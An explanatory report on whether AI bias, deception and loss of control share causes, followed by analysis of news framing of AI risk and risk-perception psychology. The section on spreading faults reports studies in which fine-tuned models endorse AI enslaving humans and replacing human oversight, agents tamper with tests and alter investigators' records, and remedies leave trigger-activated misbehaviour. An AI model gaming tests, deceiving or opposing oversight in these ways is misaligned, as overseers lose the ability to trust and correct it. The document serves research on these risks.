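Nothing similar connects bias to loss of control. A hiring model that marks down women is no harder to switch off than a fair one, and its bias doesn't hide anything else it does. A link is conceivable if a company uses one AI system to monitor others and the monitor is worse at spotting trouble in some languages, but this would be a technical blind spot, with little connection to the unfair treatment that people usually mean by bias.

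Chin and colleagues' broad definition of control links bias to loss of control in another way. By that definition, an applicant whom a biased model keeps rejecting has lost control over something important. The employer still has control and could replace the model at any time. The applicant's loss is real, but it doesn't make AI any more likely to escape everyone's control.

The most developed attempt to connect ordinary harms to catastrophe is *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024). The paper distinguishes two kinds of existential catastrophe. A "decisive" catastrophe is abrupt. In the best-known example, a superintelligent system with the goal of making paperclips takes over the world's resources and kills anyone who might turn it off. An "accumulative" catastrophe builds up through many smaller disruptions, which weaken society until a further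 shock causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where many minor emissions add up to a large total.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a scenario set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible. Automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, governments watch their citizens constantly, and hackers can break in through cheap household devices. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust any source of news turn on each other, and regional conflicts grow into wars that no one can stop.

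The scenario addresses a weakness in the usual discussion, which treats social harms and existential risks as unrelated. But discrimination plays a small part in it, appearing only under "rights infringement", as profiling that worsens existing inequalities. Without it, the power would still fail and the markets would still crash. The scenario therefore gives more reason to worry about cybersecurity and public trust than about biased hiring software. Kasirzadeh accepts that not every social risk has existential implications.

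Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a local crisis can become global. This explains how damage could spread, but not why it would be permanent. Economies and supply chains largely recovered from the pandemic.

Critics could also say that the model is too complex to predict anything. Kasirzadeh considers the complexity a strength because it reflects how societies work, and proposes monitoring for warning signs and running computer simulations. But the paper offers no validated model and leaves open how to set the critical thresholds. Until someone does that work, almost any harm could count as a step towards collapse, and it is hard to see what evidence would count against the theory.

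Others reject the connection more directly. The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as a "single decisive event", which rules out slow accumulation. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2023 that his concerns "are different" from those of the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru, which he did not consider existentially serious. Ord's position is partly a choice of definition, and Hinton's remark was a judgement about severity, so neither shows that small harms can't add up.

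### Does one fault spread to others?

Since 2025, researchers have been able to test for a common cause more directly, by teaching a model one fault and checking whether others appear.

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (gave the finished model extra training) on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. When they asked it selected questions that had nothing to do with code, 20% of its answers were misaligned. These included claims that AI should enslave humans, harmful advice and praise for Nazi ideology. The original model gave no misaligned answers to the same questions. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate after fine-tuning was about 50%.

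In the control experiments, training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a purpose such as teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model picks up on the apparent intent behind the examples. A model that learns to put security holes in a user's program without telling them may be learning to act like someone who means harm.

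Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested bias, deception and hostility to human oversight separately. They fine-tuned eight openly available models on 13 sets of bad examples, such as wrong legal advice or faulty mathematics, and put 3,202 questions to them. For 12 of the sets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers. They measured each change as a share of the room a model had to get worse:

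Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

Here r is the rate of bad answers before the extra training and r′ is the rate after it. A model whose rate rose from 60% to 80% would score 0.5, because that is half of the possible increase.

| Behaviour | How they tested it | Bad examples | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Pressing the model to deny a fact | 0.43 | −0.11 |
| Discrimination | Asking questions that invite a stereotyped guess | 0.24 | −0.01 |
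| Hostility to oversight | Asking whether it agrees with statements such as that AI should replace human oversight | 0.23 | 0.00 |

All three got worse together, even though none of the 13 sets was designed to teach any of them. This is the best evidence so far that bias and deception can have a common cause inside a language model. The deception score can make the rise in deception look larger than it was, because the models already gave deceptive answers to between 40% and 70% of the questions. For example, one model's score of 0.43 reflects a rise of only about 12 percentage points.

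Domingues and colleagues also report that a single shared dimension explains 77.5% of the variation across eight behaviours. They had already subtracted the average effect of each training set, so much of the remaining variation was between models. The figure may largely mean that some models are easier to corrupt than others. One model, Qwen3.8-27B, barely changed, possibly because its unusual design limited what the extra training could change. They ran each combination of model and training set only once, and AI models judged the answers.

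Other experiments manipulate the suspected cause directly. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a pattern of internal activity shared by four unrelated kinds of bad training. Suppressing the pattern during training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to a model with no bad training raised them to as much as 45.4%. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) instead proposes that narrow training wears away a model's earlier safety training. That can't fully explain the effect, because Betley and colleagues also found it in a model that had never had safety training.

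If the faults shared a single cause, fixing one should fix the rest. The evidence on this is mixed. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised a model's rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7% and lowered its honesty score from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty then raised the honesty score to 79.4%, but 24.2% of the answers were still misaligned.

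Retraining works better. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that retraining on 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the effect of the insecure code. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that retraining usually brought misalignment close to zero, whichever task had caused it. But Domingues and colleagues warn that some remedies only hide the problem, leaving a model that passes ordinary tests but misbehaves when a particular trigger appears.

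There is some evidence that training a model to deceive can also make it express prejudice. In *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks* (2025), researchers trained models to mislead users and then measured how toxic their answers were on other subjects. The average toxicity score rose from 0.18 to 0.26 for GPT-4o and from 0.20 to 0.32 for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and some of the new answers stereotyped Muslims and Black people.

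There is almost no evidence in the other direction, from bias to deception. The closest study is *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), which trained models on feedback from different demographic groups. Models trained on women's feedback were slightly less toxic than those trained on men's, for example, but the researchers found no significant spread from one measured trait to another. However, they studied ordinary differences of opinion and measured only toxicity and emotional awareness.

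None of these experiments comes close to producing a loss of control. A model that agrees that AI should replace human oversight hasn't tried to escape that oversight, and Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour they found as "non-goal-directed". Most of the training data was also artificial and deliberately bad. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, training on incorrect answers written by people led to broad misalignment only if the model had become slightly incoherent or was slightly misaligned to begin with.

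### Should AI ethics and AI safety be one field?

Researchers who study bias and those who study loss of control mostly belong to separate communities, known as AI ethics and AI safety. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh identified four ways the two communities relate: open confrontation, ignoring each other, working in parallel but separately, and "critical bridging", which looks for shared problems without denying the disagreements.

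Kasirzadeh argues for more unity because risks can build up unnoticed in the gaps between separate frameworks. Methods can also transfer between safety and ethics research, as interpretability work already has. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* proposes shared research programmes and venues. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compared 3,555 papers and found that both communities worry about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance.

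The same comparison found differences that a merger wouldn't remove. Ethics researchers have mostly studied injustice and tangible harm, while safety researchers try to anticipate what more capable systems might do. The two kinds of work require different skills. To find the bias in the hospital algorithm, Obermeyer and colleagues needed medical records and knowledge of American health care, not expertise in how an AI system might copy itself. Assuming that a general remedy will fix bias is also risky, because *Aligned but Blind* found that alignment training can make it worse.

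The experiments on spreading faults are a good reason to test for these faults together. A team that fine-tunes a model on financial advice should check it for both dishonesty and prejudice, whichever community the team belongs to. The experiments are a much weaker reason to create a single field with a single set of remedies.

In the table below, "demonstrated" means that someone has shown the effect in at least one real or experimental system, though it may not be common.

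| Link | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Imperfect measure → bias | Demonstrated | Predicting cost instead of illness disadvantaged Black patients |
| Imperfect measure → misleading answers | Demonstrated | Training on people's ratings made answers more convincing but no more accurate |
| Imperfect measure → unwanted goals that last beyond the task | Plausible | Agents tamper with tests to score well, but few results show what they would do with no score at stake |
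| One trained fault → both bias and deception | Demonstrated | Both rose in most models after narrow bad training, but not in the controls |
| Deception → failures of control that are harder to detect | Demonstrated | Agents altered records that investigators used |
| Deception → loss of control | Plausible | It also requires capability, access and persistence |
| Many social harms → existential catastrophe | Plausible | The mechanism is coherent, but nobody has a validated model of it |
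| Bias → loss of control | Unsupported | No experiment or incident shows a path |

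## How does news coverage group and word AI risks?

Many people first learn about AI risks such as bias, deception and loss of control from the news, where editors decide which risks to cover in the same story and how to describe them. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos measured some of those choices in English-language articles from six countries.

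They searched for 40 terms, such as "chatbot" and "facial recognition", in online news from January 2022 to October 2024, and downloaded 31,252 articles. Paywalls and dead links blocked most of the rest. OpenAI's GPT-4o then picked out the articles that described an effect of AI, summarised every harm in them, and put each harm into one of the seven domains of the MIT taxonomy. This left 12,385 articles with an average of about three harms each. An article counts towards every domain its harms fall into, so the shares below can overlap.

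| Country | Articles | Economic and environmental harms | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxicity | AI system safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7,983 | 37.4% | 31.1% | 20.2% | 20.1% |
| United Kingdom | 2,114 | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% | 18.9% |
| India | 1,255 | 28.9% | 34.6% | 15.5% | 14.8% |
| Australia | 561 | 34.6% | 38.7% | 20.5% | 14.4% |
| Israel | 266 | 25.2% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 21.4% |
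| South Africa | 206 | 44.7% | 32.5% | 24.3% | 18.4% |

Economic and environmental harms got the most coverage in the United States and South Africa, and malicious use got the most in the other four. Human-computer interaction, the domain that covers overreliance on AI and passive loss of control, got the least coverage everywhere, with 9.3% of articles overall.

Malicious use leads in the British coverage by only 804 articles to 779, so Allaham and colleagues overstate the result when they conclude that the UK "deems" it the most important category. The South African and Israeli figures each depend heavily on one site, because the Daily Maverick and the Jerusalem Post each supplied more than 70% of their country's articles. The American emphasis on economic harm may also partly reflect the sample, 30% of which comes from Forbes, Fortune, Business Insider and CNBC.

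### How reliable was the coding?

The researchers checked GPT-4o against their own labels using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when the model applies a label wrongly or misses a case that deserved it. GPT-4o scored 0.82 at finding articles that described an effect of AI, and an average of 0.90 at sorting harms into domains. Scores by domain ranged from 0.76 for human-computer interaction to 1.00 for AI system safety. Each test used 300 examples, so a single domain had only about 43 on average, and a perfect score on so few is weaker evidence than it looks. The paper does not report how often human coders agreed with one another.

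The model probably missed some relevant articles, because it found an effect of AI in 67% of the full collection, whereas the researchers found one in 77% of their random sample. Random mistakes tend to blur differences between countries, so they can't easily explain a large gap, but mistakes that depended on an outlet's style could.

The results are reported only for the seven domains, which is a larger problem for anyone interested in loss of control. "AI system safety" covers both chatbots that make mistakes and AI systems that escape their makers' control, so a newspaper could score highly on it without ever mentioning loss of control.

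### Left and right in the United States

Allaham and colleagues compared the American articles using political ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a site that grades news outlets. Outlets rated "right" covered malicious use most (43.1% of their articles), followed by discrimination and toxicity (36.1%) and economic and environmental harms (25.7%). Outlets rated "left" covered economic and environmental harms (36.7%) and malicious use (36.2%) almost equally, and discrimination and toxicity less often (24.9%).

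Right-wing outlets wrote more about discrimination than left-wing outlets did, but they often meant something different by it. Their examples included Google's Gemini drawing the Founding Fathers as people of colour and ChatGPT giving answers skewed against conservatives. Left-wing outlets reported on mortgage algorithms that turned down applicants of colour, and on the arrest of a pregnant woman whom facial recognition had wrongly matched to a carjacking suspect. The data combine political and social bias in one category.

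Coverage of malicious use split in a similar way. Right-wing outlets worried that the government would "make AI woke", while left-wing outlets worried that AI would "push far-right agenda on social media". On AI system safety, left-wing outlets wrote about guardrails that are easy to break, and right-wing outlets wrote about extinction and loss of control over civilisation.

These are selected examples, and the researchers didn't count politicised phrases, so the study can't show how common such language was or which side used more of it. GPT-4o summarised the articles before they were coded, so some of the quoted wording may be the model's and not a journalist's.

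The "right" group is also narrow. Five sites, including Hot Air, the Daily Caller and NewsBusters, supplied over 90% of its articles, and NewsBusters exists to expose liberal bias in the media. Forbes, Fortune and Fox Business supplied over 90% of the "right-center" group, which had the highest share of economic and environmental harms of any group (40.2%). So the widest gap in coverage of these harms, between "right" and "right-center" outlets, is largely a gap between partisan commentary and the business press. In earlier British research, a 2018 study found that right-leaning outlets stressed economics and geopolitics while left-leaning ones stressed ethics, but a 2023 study of headlines found no strong polarisation.

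### Separate vocabularies, one side of an argument

Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, started from the words used in news articles and tweets rather than a ready-made list of risks. They collected 371,312 newspaper articles and about 1.4 million posts by verified Twitter accounts, mostly from 2018 to 2023 or 2024. From each article they kept only the text within two sentences of an AI term, about 84 words out of 789, so that unrelated passages wouldn't affect the results.

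A program then represented each word as a list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts had similar numbers. A second step grouped these data into clusters, which the researchers named. In the news, the words nearest the "Bias" cluster included "discrimination", "racial" and "stereotypes". On Twitter, the words nearest "Existential Risk" included "take over", "destroy" and "wipe out". The two subjects therefore have distinct vocabularies, though this doesn't show how often one article contains both. Anthis and colleagues call the clusters "atomic frames", but the clusters are closer to topics, since one about bias doesn't show whether a writer is alarmed by it or dismissive.

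The study draws on 57 interviews with 44 AI professionals found through LinkedIn. Three arguments kept coming up: whether people should build AI from expert rules or let it learn from huge amounts of data, whether AI is a tool or something more like a coworker, and whether to slow its development down or speed it up.

The argument over speed matters most for grouping, because people who want to slow down can cite bias, existential risk, or both. Interviewees who engaged with moral questions tended to stress either the benefits or the dangers, not a mix. The risks seem to be grouped by their shared remedy, which requires no causal link between them.

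People also grouped risks by who was to blame for them. Deepak, a data scientist, worried about AI's use of resources and the power of a few companies. He linked the two by comparing them to colonial India, where British traders bought cheap cotton, processed it in Britain and sold it back. Another interviewee, Sergio, said he would "switch off completely" at the word "catastrophic".

Anthis and colleagues suggest that warnings can lose part of their message as they spread. "Superintelligence is coming, so we need strict regulation" may become "superintelligence is coming", which excites investors. Their example is OpenAI's Sam Altman, who credited Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of slowing AI down, with a critical role in the decision to start the company. This one example shows only that it can happen, and the researchers say their methods can't support strong causal claims. One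 person coded all the interviews, and AI professionals don't represent newspaper readers well.

### Counting terms that appear together

Neither study reports how often each pair of risks appears in the same article. Allaham and colleagues' totals do show that articles often covered more than one domain, since the average article fell into about one and a half.

The first step is to choose a unit of text, such as an article, and count how many units contain each term and how many contain both. The second is to work out how many would contain both by chance. Suppose that out of 1,000 articles, 200 contain "bias" and 50 contain "extinction". If the terms were unrelated, a fifth of the extinction articles would also contain "bias":

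expected = (200 × 50) / 1,000 = 10

If 25 articles mention both extinction and bias, the pair is 2.5 times as common as it would be by chance. Half of the extinction articles then mention bias, but only one in eight of the bias articles mentions extinction.

Article length alone could produce this result, even if journalists don't link the two subjects. If 200 of the articles were long round-ups of AI news, for example, each would cover more subjects, so any two subjects would be more likely to appear together.

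| Type of article | Articles | With "bias" | With "extinction" | Both, by chance | Both, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long round-ups | 200 | 120 | 40 | 24 | 24 |
| Short articles | 800 | 80 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 50 | 10 | 25 |

Within each type, the terms appear together exactly as often as expected by chance. They exceed that rate only when the researcher pools the two types. Counting by sentence or short passage reduces this problem, but it misses links that a writer develops over several paragraphs.

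Co-occurrence counts also don't distinguish texts that group two risks together from texts that contrast them. "AI threatens us with bias and extinction" and "Bias is real, but extinction is a fantasy" each count as one co-occurrence, although the second writer is trying to separate the two subjects. Researchers have to read at least a sample of the matches to see which is which.

Content analysis can measure how prominent a subject is, what appears next to it, and the tone of the words around it. For example, in 30 years of New York Times coverage, Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz found growing concern about losing control of AI and hope for its use in healthcare. Researchers need experiments, not content analysis, to find out what readers came to believe.

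A count of articles cannot by itself show that coverage is out of proportion to the danger. That would take an independent estimate of the danger and an agreed rule for how much coverage a danger of that size should get, and no such rule exists. An unlikely but irreversible disaster might deserve more coverage than its probability suggests, and a steady harm such as biased hiring may get too little because there is rarely anything new to report about it.

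### September 2026

In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, left Anthropic and wrote on X that the company and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that this was "not unreasonable", and the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god." Ball recounts the episode in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an essay for Prospect.

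The July break-in at Hugging Face was still in the news, and some outlets connected it to the resignation. Open Magazine's *'AI could kill us all'* listed both "AI extinction" and "Hugging Face" as keywords. The break-in is evidence about what agents did to one company during a test, and an argument from that to extinction needs several more steps, but a program that counted keywords would still record a link between the two.

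Semafor, Scientific American and The Intercept handled the mixture differently in their headlines and summaries. Semafor's first headline, on 9 September, was *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* (Chivers, 2026). A day later it published *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). Its summary quotes Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, on a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". People could survive a loss of control, strictly defined, so the quotation doesn't by itself reaffirm a warning about extinction. A reader who saw only the headline and summary would probably think loss of control and extinction were the same thing.

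Semafor ran a column with the opposite view the next day. In *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself* (2026), Albergotti argued that blind belief in such warnings means missing "real risks", such as economic or societal destabilisation. The news story merged two risks and the column contrasted them with others, which is a good reason not to assign a whole outlet a single frame.

Scientific American kept extinction and security apart. The summary of Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* says that people inside the laboratories fear extinction, while security experts think incidents "already on record" call for tighter oversight, "not panic". This is the clearest of the three about evidence, because it separates a forecast from past events. But it also makes the two positions look like rivals. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% has good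 reason to want tighter oversight too, and "panic" is a loaded word for that person's view.

The Intercept headline *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) presents existing harms and the dangers executives warn about as competing for attention. The harms in the article's summary are data centres and "AI war machines", which have little in common except that they exist now. Calling the warnings a "distraction" implies that they draw attention away from existing harms, and the evidence for that is contested. Calling the existing harms "real" implies, without argument, that the other dangers are not. The headline also blames chief executives, although this wave of coverage began with an employee who had resigned in protest at their companies' behaviour.

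Other writing groups dangers by their outcome. A passage quoted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Could Possibly End Humanity. How Are Humans Supposed to Process That?* (2026) lists a bioweapon attack, a global drone war, a nuclear bomb and the gradual hoarding of the world's resources. All four end in ruin, but they need different safeguards. Screening synthetic DNA orders, for example, guards against a bioweapon attack but would do nothing about the hoarding.

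By the middle of the month, the media were also covering the coverage itself. On the Media's *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate* tried to explain a "feverish debate", and Linehan (2026), in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, complained in the Irish Times that the media had given people too few answers. Ball argues that reporters deferred to the people who make the technology, assuming they must know best, and that the real counter-argument concerns "the framing" and not the probabilities. The complaint about deference is fair, because a job at Anthropic doesn't make a figure of 10% correct. But criticism of the framing can't replace questions about the number. A reporter could have asked Hubinger what sequence of events the estimate depended on, and which of those steps anyone had observed.

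## Why might a list of dangers feel more or less threatening than one danger?

Some psychological theories predict that readers will find a list of three dangers more threatening than a single danger, and others predict the opposite. Their evidence comes from subjects such as medical diagnoses, gifts and vaccines, so their implications for AI texts, including the example sentence on deception, discrimination and escape from human control, are only predictions.

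### Naming the parts of an event

By the ordinary rules of probability, the chance of an event stays the same however somebody describes it. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions instead of events. Each description has some "support", meaning the strength of the evidence that a person sees for it. The judged probability of A rather than B is A's share of the total:

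P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Suppose a reader is judging whether AI will cause a disaster within ten years. In made-up units, "disaster" has a support of 2 and "no disaster" has 8, so the reader puts the chance at 2/10, or 0.20. A writer then names particular kinds of disaster, whose support totals 3. The reader's estimate rises to 3/11, or about 0.27, although the reader has learned nothing new about AI. If the writer then names ways people could prevent a disaster, and the support for "no disaster" rises from 8 to 12, the estimate falls back to 3/15, or 0.20.

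According to the theory, the rise occurs because naming a part can remind people of something they had overlooked or draw their attention to something they already knew.

A longer list seems to raise some of doctors' probability estimates and lower others. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) described a patient with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors. Half of them estimated the chances of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The rest had a longer list that also named appendicitis and two other conditions. The first group gave "none of the above" 50%, while the second gave the three added conditions and "none of the above" a total of 69%. The estimate for gastroenteritis was 31% in the first group and 16% in the second. A longer list can therefore make each item on it seem less likely if the items are rival explanations.

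In another of their experiments, 52 doctors each estimated the chance of one of four outcomes for a man who had had a heart attack. Exactly one of the four had to happen, yet the average estimates totalled 164%. When medical students judged only two outcomes, surviving the hospital stay or dying during it, the total was 99%. People therefore underrate alternatives that nobody has spelled out, rather than simply overrating whatever they are asked about.

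In the test closest to a newspaper's list of dangers, students read the same facts about a patient with a fever and a headache. Some also read that many diagnoses were possible, "including sinusitis", and 20% of them recommended a brain scan. Others read a longer list that included a brain infection and bleeding around the brain, and 32% of them recommended a scan. Some students may have taken the longer list as a hint from an expert, though, and newspaper readers could do the same.

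Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, found that one piece of evidence can inflate several estimates. They told 115 people that a student was majoring in one of four social sciences and had taken a certain course, and asked for the probability of each major. All but seven people gave probabilities that added up to more than 100%. The totals were higher for a course such as statistics, which suits all four majors, than for French literature, which suits none well. News of the Hugging Face break-in might similarly raise a reader's estimates of several AI dangers. This could be reasonable with AI, because the dangers can all come true together, whereas the student had only one major.

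Support theory makes two claims. The first is that people's separate estimates for the parts of an event add up to too much. Researchers have often confirmed this, even among professional options traders, though Macchi, Osherson and Krantz, in *A note on superadditive probability judgment*, identified conditions in which the estimates add up to less than 100%. The second claim, which is the one that matters for lists, is that naming the parts within a single description raises the estimate for the whole. This claim has less evidence behind it. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, call the effect "not a robust phenomenon" and point out that two of the theory's own supporters predicted it in three tests and found it in only two.

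People may also start by giving every category an equal share and then adjust too little. A 2025 replication of experiments on this effect found it to be weaker than in the original, and inconsistent in some scenarios. FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an entry in a database of replications, lists the outcome as mixed. The effect may apply to the expert survey in which participants divided 100 points among five levels of harm. An equal split would give 20% to "catastrophic", and the panel's highest estimate for any risk was 21.5%. That may be a coincidence, and other risks scored well below 20%. Repeating the survey with three levels instead of five would help show whether the number of levels influenced the estimates.

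Support theory predicts that the sentence about AI will make readers think serious harm from AI is more likely than "AI is dangerous" alone would. The theory only loosely fits this case, because it deals with one event split into parts that don't overlap. Here, deception could be a step towards escape, and two of the three clauses describe things that already happen.

### When an example lowers the estimate

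Naming a part can also have the opposite effect. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski gave 162 students short descriptions, such as one of Sarah, a happy eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. Some students judged how likely Sarah was to hate some types of pets. Others judged how likely she was to hate "tarantulas or some other types of pets", or "horses or some other types of pets". All three questions have the same correct answer, since the last two still cover every pet.

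| What the students judged | Average estimate, across all the descriptions |
|---|---|
| The category alone | 56.2% |
| The category with a likely example, such as tarantulas | 57.3% |
| The category with an unlikely example, such as horses | 44.6% |

The likely example barely changed the estimate, while the unlikely one lowered it by more than 11 points. Reminding students of horses did not have the same effect. When they memorised a list containing the word and then judged the category alone, their average estimate was 55.0%.

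Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, found that listing atypical examples of a category can make it seem less likely. In one case, people thought death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" was less likely than death from "a disease". They propose that people understand a category through its typical members. Somebody who hears "disease" may think of cancer and heart attacks, but stop thinking of those when the three other illnesses are named. Typical examples change the estimate little because people were already thinking of them. An atypical example can raise the estimate if it is more probable than whatever it displaces.

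On this account, the effect of the sentence about AI depends on what the reader is judging. If the question is whether AI will cause a catastrophe, and the reader's typical catastrophe is a machine takeover, discrimination is a weak example and naming it should lower the reader's estimate of the risk. If the question is whether AI will harm anybody at all, discrimination is a strong example, and naming it should raise the estimate or leave it unchanged. An experiment that asked only one of these questions could easily give a misleading result.

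The variety of the examples also matters. *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment* (Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai) reports four experiments, with 1,115 people in total, that compared similar examples with diverse ones. One experiment used a lottery with 100 tickets, in which somebody had bought every ticket above 50. People rated the likelihood of a win with "#57, #74, #89 or any other of their lottery tickets" at 3.98 on a six-point scale, but at 3.68 when the named tickets were 70, 72 and 74. The chance of winning was one half in both cases. The effect is small, and the experiments didn't establish why it happens. It suggests that "deception, discrimination and loss of control" would make harm from AI seem more likely than "bias in hiring, lending and policing" would, even if the examples were otherwise equally convincing.

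In six studies reported in *Unpacking Unpacking*, Redden and Frederick (2011) found that spelling out the details of an event can make the event seem less likely, especially when people could already think of those details easily. They argue that a more complicated description is harder to take in, and that people treat this difficulty as a sign that the event is improbable.

Numbers can have a similar effect. In *The Unlikelihood Effect*, Karmarkar and Kupor (2022) told people that everyone had a 58% chance of catching an infection from a flea bite. Some also read the names of seven fleas that carried it, and others saw a separate probability for each flea, such as 8%. Across the experiments, people thought an outcome was less likely when they saw the small probabilities of its separate causes, even though they could also see the total. The sentence about AI contains no numbers, so this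 wouldn't apply to it, but it could apply to a report that gives the overall chance of an AI disaster as 20% and then divides that figure among ten causes.

### Adding and averaging

Support theory mostly treats evidence as adding up, but research on how people form impressions suggests that they often average it instead. *The Presenter's Paradox* (Weaver, Garcia and Schwarz, 2012) reported seven studies in which people assembling a package included everything favourable they had, while people judging it marked it down for the weaker items. In one study, presenters spent more on an addition meant to make a bundle look more expensive, but it made the bundle seem cheaper to the people judging it.

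*Too much information* (2012), a summary of the research, reports that the effect also appeared with penalties, not just with pleasant things. According to ConversionXL, a marketing site, one comparison set a $750 fine against the same fine plus two hours of community service. The second penalty is harsher, but a person who averages its two parts will think it milder.

Here is what the two rules would do with invented ratings of threat out of 10, where escape from human control gets 9, deception 6 and discrimination 3:

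| Dangers in the text | If readers add | If readers average |
|---|---|---|
| Escape | 9 | 9 |
| Discrimination | 3 | 3 |
| Escape and discrimination | 12 | 6 |
| Escape, discrimination and deception | 18 | 6 |

Readers may give some items more weight than others, but a weighted average can't be higher than the score of the most threatening item. If escape scores 9, discrimination scores 3, and escape counts double, the average is (9 + 9 + 3) / 3, or 7.

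If readers average the dangers in a list, an advocate who adds biased hiring to a warning about human extinction to strengthen it would weaken it instead. But a text about biased hiring would become more alarming if it also mentioned extinction, so researchers on bias who object to grouping the two may be giving up some of the attention they want.

The same research group extended the result to arguments. *Top 10 Reasons* (2014) found that a message with only strong reasons persuaded people more than one that added weaker reasons, even though the reasons were independent. Such a message resembles a newspaper column more than a bundle of products does.

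People seem to average the items in a package when they see it alone and add them when they compare two packages side by side, as Weaver and Garcia found in four studies reported in *The adding-and-averaging effect in bundles of information*. Krüger et al. (2014), in *The Presenter's Paradox Revisited*, also found that people liked a bundle more when they could compare it directly with the main product alone. They suggest that the comparison draws attention to the extra item. Most people read one article at a time, so the sentence about AI should feel less threatening to them than its last clause would alone. An official who compares a three-item list of risks with a one-item list should find the longer list more threatening.

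How threatening a list feels may also depend on the kind of judgement readers make. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski suggest that people add when they think about frequencies and average when they think about resemblance. They cite an experiment about Linda, an outspoken and socially conscious woman. People found "Linda is a journalist" better supported than "Linda is a journalist or a realtor", although the second statement is true whenever the first is. The anomaly disappeared when the question was about a randomly chosen American. Readers can think about how often discrimination happens, but loss of control in the strict sense has never happened, so they have little to judge it by except its resemblance to something else, perhaps a film.

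The two theories may also both be right, because they concern different quantities. Support theory predicts how likely something seems, and averaging research mostly measures how good or bad it seems. After reading the sentence about AI, a person could think that harm is more likely but less grave. A questionnaire with a single item about "threat" would mix the two judgments.

### Dread and the unknown

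Other research considers what kind of danger each item is. *Perception of Risk* (Slovic, 1987) reviewed surveys in which people rated dozens of hazards on qualities such as how new and how controllable they were. Because many of the ratings rose and fell together, statistical analysis could reduce them to two main dimensions. "Dread" covers hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal, involuntary and unfair in whom they hurt. "Unknown" covers hazards that are new, hard to observe, slow to show their effects and poorly understood by science. Nuclear power scored high on both.

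Public judgments of how risky a hazard is depend mainly on dread. This is one of the most consistent results in the field, and a repeat of the original ratings in 1987 gave similar answers. Researchers still disagree about what this result means. Most of the questions behind the dread score are about consequences and control, not feelings, so the score may just show that people worry more about worse outcomes.

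The three AI terms seem to belong in different places, but this is an inference from their meanings, and readers might rate them differently.

| Term | Dread | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Moderate: people don't choose it and it is unfair, but it usually harms them one at a time | Moderate: a rejected applicant can't see it, though researchers can measure it |
| Deception | Depends on the stakes: low for a flattering chatbot, higher for a system that fools its safety testers | High: successful deception is invisible to the person deceived |
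| Loss of control | High: uncontrollable by definition, and possibly worldwide and permanent | High: it has no precedent, and experts disagree about it |

Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception*, a guide for journalists, explains why a danger like bias may get less attention than its harm warrants. People tend to fear a plane crash more than heart disease, which kills far more people but one at a time.

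Slovic also argued that an accident can matter more for what it signals than for the damage it does. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody, but it had enormous costs for the industry because people took it as a warning about a technology they didn't understand. People could take the Hugging Face break-in as a similar warning about AI.

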